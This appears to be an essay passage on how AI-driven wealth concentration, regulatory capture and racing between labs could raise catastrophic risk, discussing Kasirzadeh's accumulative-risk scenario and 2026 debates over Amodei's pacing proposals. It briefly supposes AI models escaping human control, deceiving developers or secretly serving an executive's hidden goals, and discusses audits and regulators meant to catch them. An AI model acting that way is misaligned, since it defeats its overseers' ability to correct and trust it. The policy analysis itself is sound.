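Sienicki and Sienicki point out that neither a long period without recovery nor a low estimated chance of recovery proves that recovery is impossible. This is a strong objection to claims of lock-in when a government can still lose an election or its police can still refuse orders. It is less useful for deciding what to do, because proof of permanence could come only after it was too late to act. A 10 per cent chance that an oligarchy would be permanent might justify a great deal of effort to prevent it.

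### How smaller harms could add up to a catastrophe

The argument about causes does not require the oligarchy to be permanent, or even fully established. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis is that an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline, as when a superintelligent system seizes the world's resources for a goal of its own. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this second process to climate change, where no single emission does much harm.

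She uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect each other, to explain how small harms could grow. A disturbance in one part spreads to connected parts and grows as they react to it. If the system is near a threshold, the disturbance can tip it into a different state. For example, a trading program's small error might lower a price, and other programs might react by selling, which lowers it further. Buyers would stop the fall in a sound market, but it could bankrupt a bank if the market is fragile.

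Kasirzadeh's main illustration is a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Corporate resistance to taxes has kept governments from paying an adequate basic income. Fake videos have left people unsure what to believe, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, distrustful governments fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

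Concentrated wealth is only one of several causes in this scenario. It leaves many people poor and angry before the attack, and the owners' political influence blocks a policy that would have helped. The weakest step is the last one, from terrible wars to a collapse that no later generation could repair. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, but replies that today's world is far more interconnected. Her example is COVID-19, which quickly disrupted economies everywhere. But most then recovered, partly because the same connections spread vaccines. The accumulative hypothesis therefore explains how AI could cause a global disaster more convincingly than how it could cause a permanent one.

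Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, uses the distinction to criticise the common hope that a serious accident will frighten people into banning dangerous AI before it is too late. She compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. Suppose ten banks each hold $10 million in spare cash and lend it to any bank in trouble. If one loses $40 million, their combined $100 million covers the loss. Over the years they reduce their reserves to $8 million each, then $6 million, then $4.5 million. A $40 million loss at any of these points would still ruin no bank, so regulators see no reason to act. Once reserves fall to $3.9 million each, the same loss exceeds their combined $39 million.

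Accidents may therefore not give a useful warning, because the system absorbs them until it suddenly fails. Vredenburgh recommends monitoring resilience directly, as central banks have done since the 2008 crisis by testing whether banks could survive a hypothetical shock. A similar test for institutions might check whether a country could still run its elections if its main AI supplier withdrew its services.

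She is also doubtful about the precautionary principle, which roughly forbids choices that carry a significant chance of very serious harm. Suppose the rule forbids anything with more than a 1 per cent chance of causing a collapse, and each new use of AI in government or banking adds 0.01 per cent. Each use would be allowed, but after a thousand of them the chance of collapse would be 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5 per cent. The principle would recommend caution only if officials judged all the uses together, which it does not require.

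### From weak institutions to a loss of control

Concentrated wealth could also make a sudden catastrophe more likely by weakening the institutions meant to prevent one. Suppose three companies each release one major AI model a year, and 2 per cent of new models would escape human control if released. Each company's own tests catch some of these, and a government regulator catches some of the rest.

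| | Company's tests catch | Regulator catches | Chance of a dangerous release within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful companies, independent regulator | 80% | 80% | 2.4% |
| Careful companies, captured regulator | 80% | 20% | 9.2% |
| Racing companies, captured regulator | 40% | 20% | 25% |

In the first row, the chance that a given model is dangerous and gets past both checks is 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.08 per cent, and the companies release thirty models. The figures are invented, but multiplying them shows why two moderate failures can do so much damage together. A captured regulator is one that serves the companies it is supposed to supervise, which could happen if they fund politicians' campaigns or offer officials well-paid jobs.

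Concentration could also intensify the race. 80,000 Hours expects powerful people to take bigger risks to avoid losing if the winner stands to gain lasting power over everyone else. Low public trust would make both problems worse. A regulator might find that a model is dangerous, but if half the country believed that a rival company had paid for the finding, politicians could ignore it with little consequence.

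The politics of 2026 offers some evidence on whether AI fortunes weaken safety law, most clearly in Leading the Future's campaign in New York against Alex Bores, who had written an AI safety law. Legislators elsewhere could reasonably conclude that writing such a law will attract a rich opponent. But Bores had even more AI money behind him than against him, so AI donors were competing with each other as much as they were attacking regulation.

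In September, Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development, and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs endorsed one within nine hours. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a commercial "race to the bottom" can make AI's risks more acute. President Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act, according to *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026). In October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders and had come to see them as a political liability.

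A government that refuses the leading companies' requests is not simply under their control. It could still be following other wealthy people, since the investors behind Leading the Future wanted light regulation and got it. But the administration may have had its own reasons, such as competition with China, so this agreement doesn't prove that the donors caused its policy. The evidence is stronger for the part of the argument about racing than for the part about capture. Executives at rival companies said publicly that competition was making their products more dangerous, and they kept competing.

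A rule can also fail because the agency enforcing it is too small. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed a framework that would make the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate each leading model before its release. The centre could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. Suppose the centre had enough staff to finish six evaluations a year on time and companies released ten models. Four would reach the public without a completed evaluation. Wealthy companies could therefore escape some evaluations without capturing the regulator, as long as Congress kept its budget small.

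### How safety rules could entrench the leading companies

Safety law might also have the opposite fault and concentrate power further. This was the main dispute over the proposals that Amodei published at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the proposals' five principles. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and give resident evaluators the same kind of access as employees. A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without pause, and the last principle is to slow the most advanced work more generally. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) adds that a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training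 or releases.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. The charge has some force because Anthropic had just listed its shares, and its owners would gain a great deal from rules that kept out competitors. Suppose that audits and resident evaluators cost a company $50 million a year. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales, but half the revenue of one with $100 million. If the law covered only the most advanced models, the small company would be exempt at first, but would have to start paying just as it became a serious rival.

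In September, Sacks had made a different criticism, asking why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). One answer is that a company that slows down alone loses customers to its competitors, and an agreement to slow down together might break antitrust law. Sacks's question is harder to answer where a company could act alone at modest cost. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) has a section on steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily, which partly answers the criticism.

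Amodei's best defence is that some of his proposals would hurt the leading company most. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and each needs six months to build a new generation of models. If a three-month wait applied only to the strongest model, the leader's advantage would shrink to three months after one generation. If it applied to both companies, the gap would stay at six months. Evaluators with access to a company's internal work could also discover whether its executives were training a model to secretly serve them, and a company attempting capture would be unlikely to invite that scrutiny.

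Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* on 1 December that the proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic. The next day, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day. If rivals with different interests accept the same rules, those rules probably don't favour any one of them, but they could still favour all of them over newcomers.

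Some critics want regulation but don't want the industry to design it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that an unregulated race is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that bank inspectors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties, which independent monitors of AI companies cannot do. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump was wrong to say that no regulation was needed, but would not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. These objections apply more to Amodei's September plan than to his November one, which would let the government block a release.

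A president could abuse that power by approving a supporter's model and holding back a critic's. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight may make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. As a partial safeguard, the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes requiring Congress's consent before the government puts powerful AI systems to major uses, much as the Senate confirms senior officials. Congress could apply the same idea to whoever decides which models a company may release.

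Stricter safety measures could require even more central authority. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk of misaligned AI very low would take many years of slower development. The United States is not that far ahead of China, so he favours pausing AI research and negotiating an international agreement. If he is right about the time needed, a national law would not be enough. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that global institutions created to manage a technological race could last an extremely long time, so a badly designed agreement might protect people from AI but also lock in the power of whoever ran it.

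Concentration has some safety advantages. 80,000 Hours notes that a sole developer would face no pressure to neglect safety to keep up with rivals, and that fewer people could misuse dangerous systems. In the example of the three companies, a single careful company with an independent regulator would have a 0.8 per cent chance of a dangerous release in ten years, compared with 2.4 per cent for three. But if that company captured the regulator, the chance would rise to 3.2 per cent. Having fewer developers would make people safer only if the regulator stayed independent, and a monopoly worth trillions of dollars would be well placed to capture it.

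### What could still justify treating them separately

Two risks can affect each other and still need different work. Doctors treat diabetes and heart disease differently even though diabetes makes heart disease more likely. The same could be true of institutional erosion and catastrophic loss of control if the remedies, evidence and expertise differ enough.

Many of the remedies do differ. Taxing large fortunes would not reveal that a model was deceiving its developers, and even a perfect test for deception would not give voters any influence over the model's owners. In June, Anthropic made two separate proposals, either of which Congress could pass without the other. One called for mandatory tests for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and the other was an economic plan with capital accounts, wage insurance and a larger safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO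 says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

Kasirzadeh wants researchers to stop treating social and existential risks as unrelated, but she also recommends different kinds of oversight. She thinks sudden catastrophes call for central control of advanced AI, similar to the control of nuclear weapons, while accumulating harms call for a network of regulators who each watch one part of society and share what they find. A bank supervisor is more likely than a weapons inspector to notice that every lender has come to rely on the same AI model.

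The evidence also comes from different places. Researchers can test a model for deception in a laboratory and may have an answer within weeks. To study an oligarchy, they have to follow slow changes in ownership, legislation and court decisions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest new measures, including AI's share of national income (counted separately from labour and capital), the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws. None of these would help an engineer decide whether a particular model was safe to release. Collecting and interpreting them would take economists, political scientists and anthropologists, few of whom could examine the inside of a neural network.

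The separation works less well for remedies that affect both risks. Audits of a model's hidden goals can catch both an AI system that serves itself and one that secretly serves its company's chief executive. 80,000 Hours recommends them for both reasons, but if separate agencies handled the two risks, each might leave the other to pay for the audits. Safety officials would also need to consult the competition authority before limiting how many companies can build advanced AI, and the authority would need to ask them what people could do with a company's best model before forcing the company to share it.
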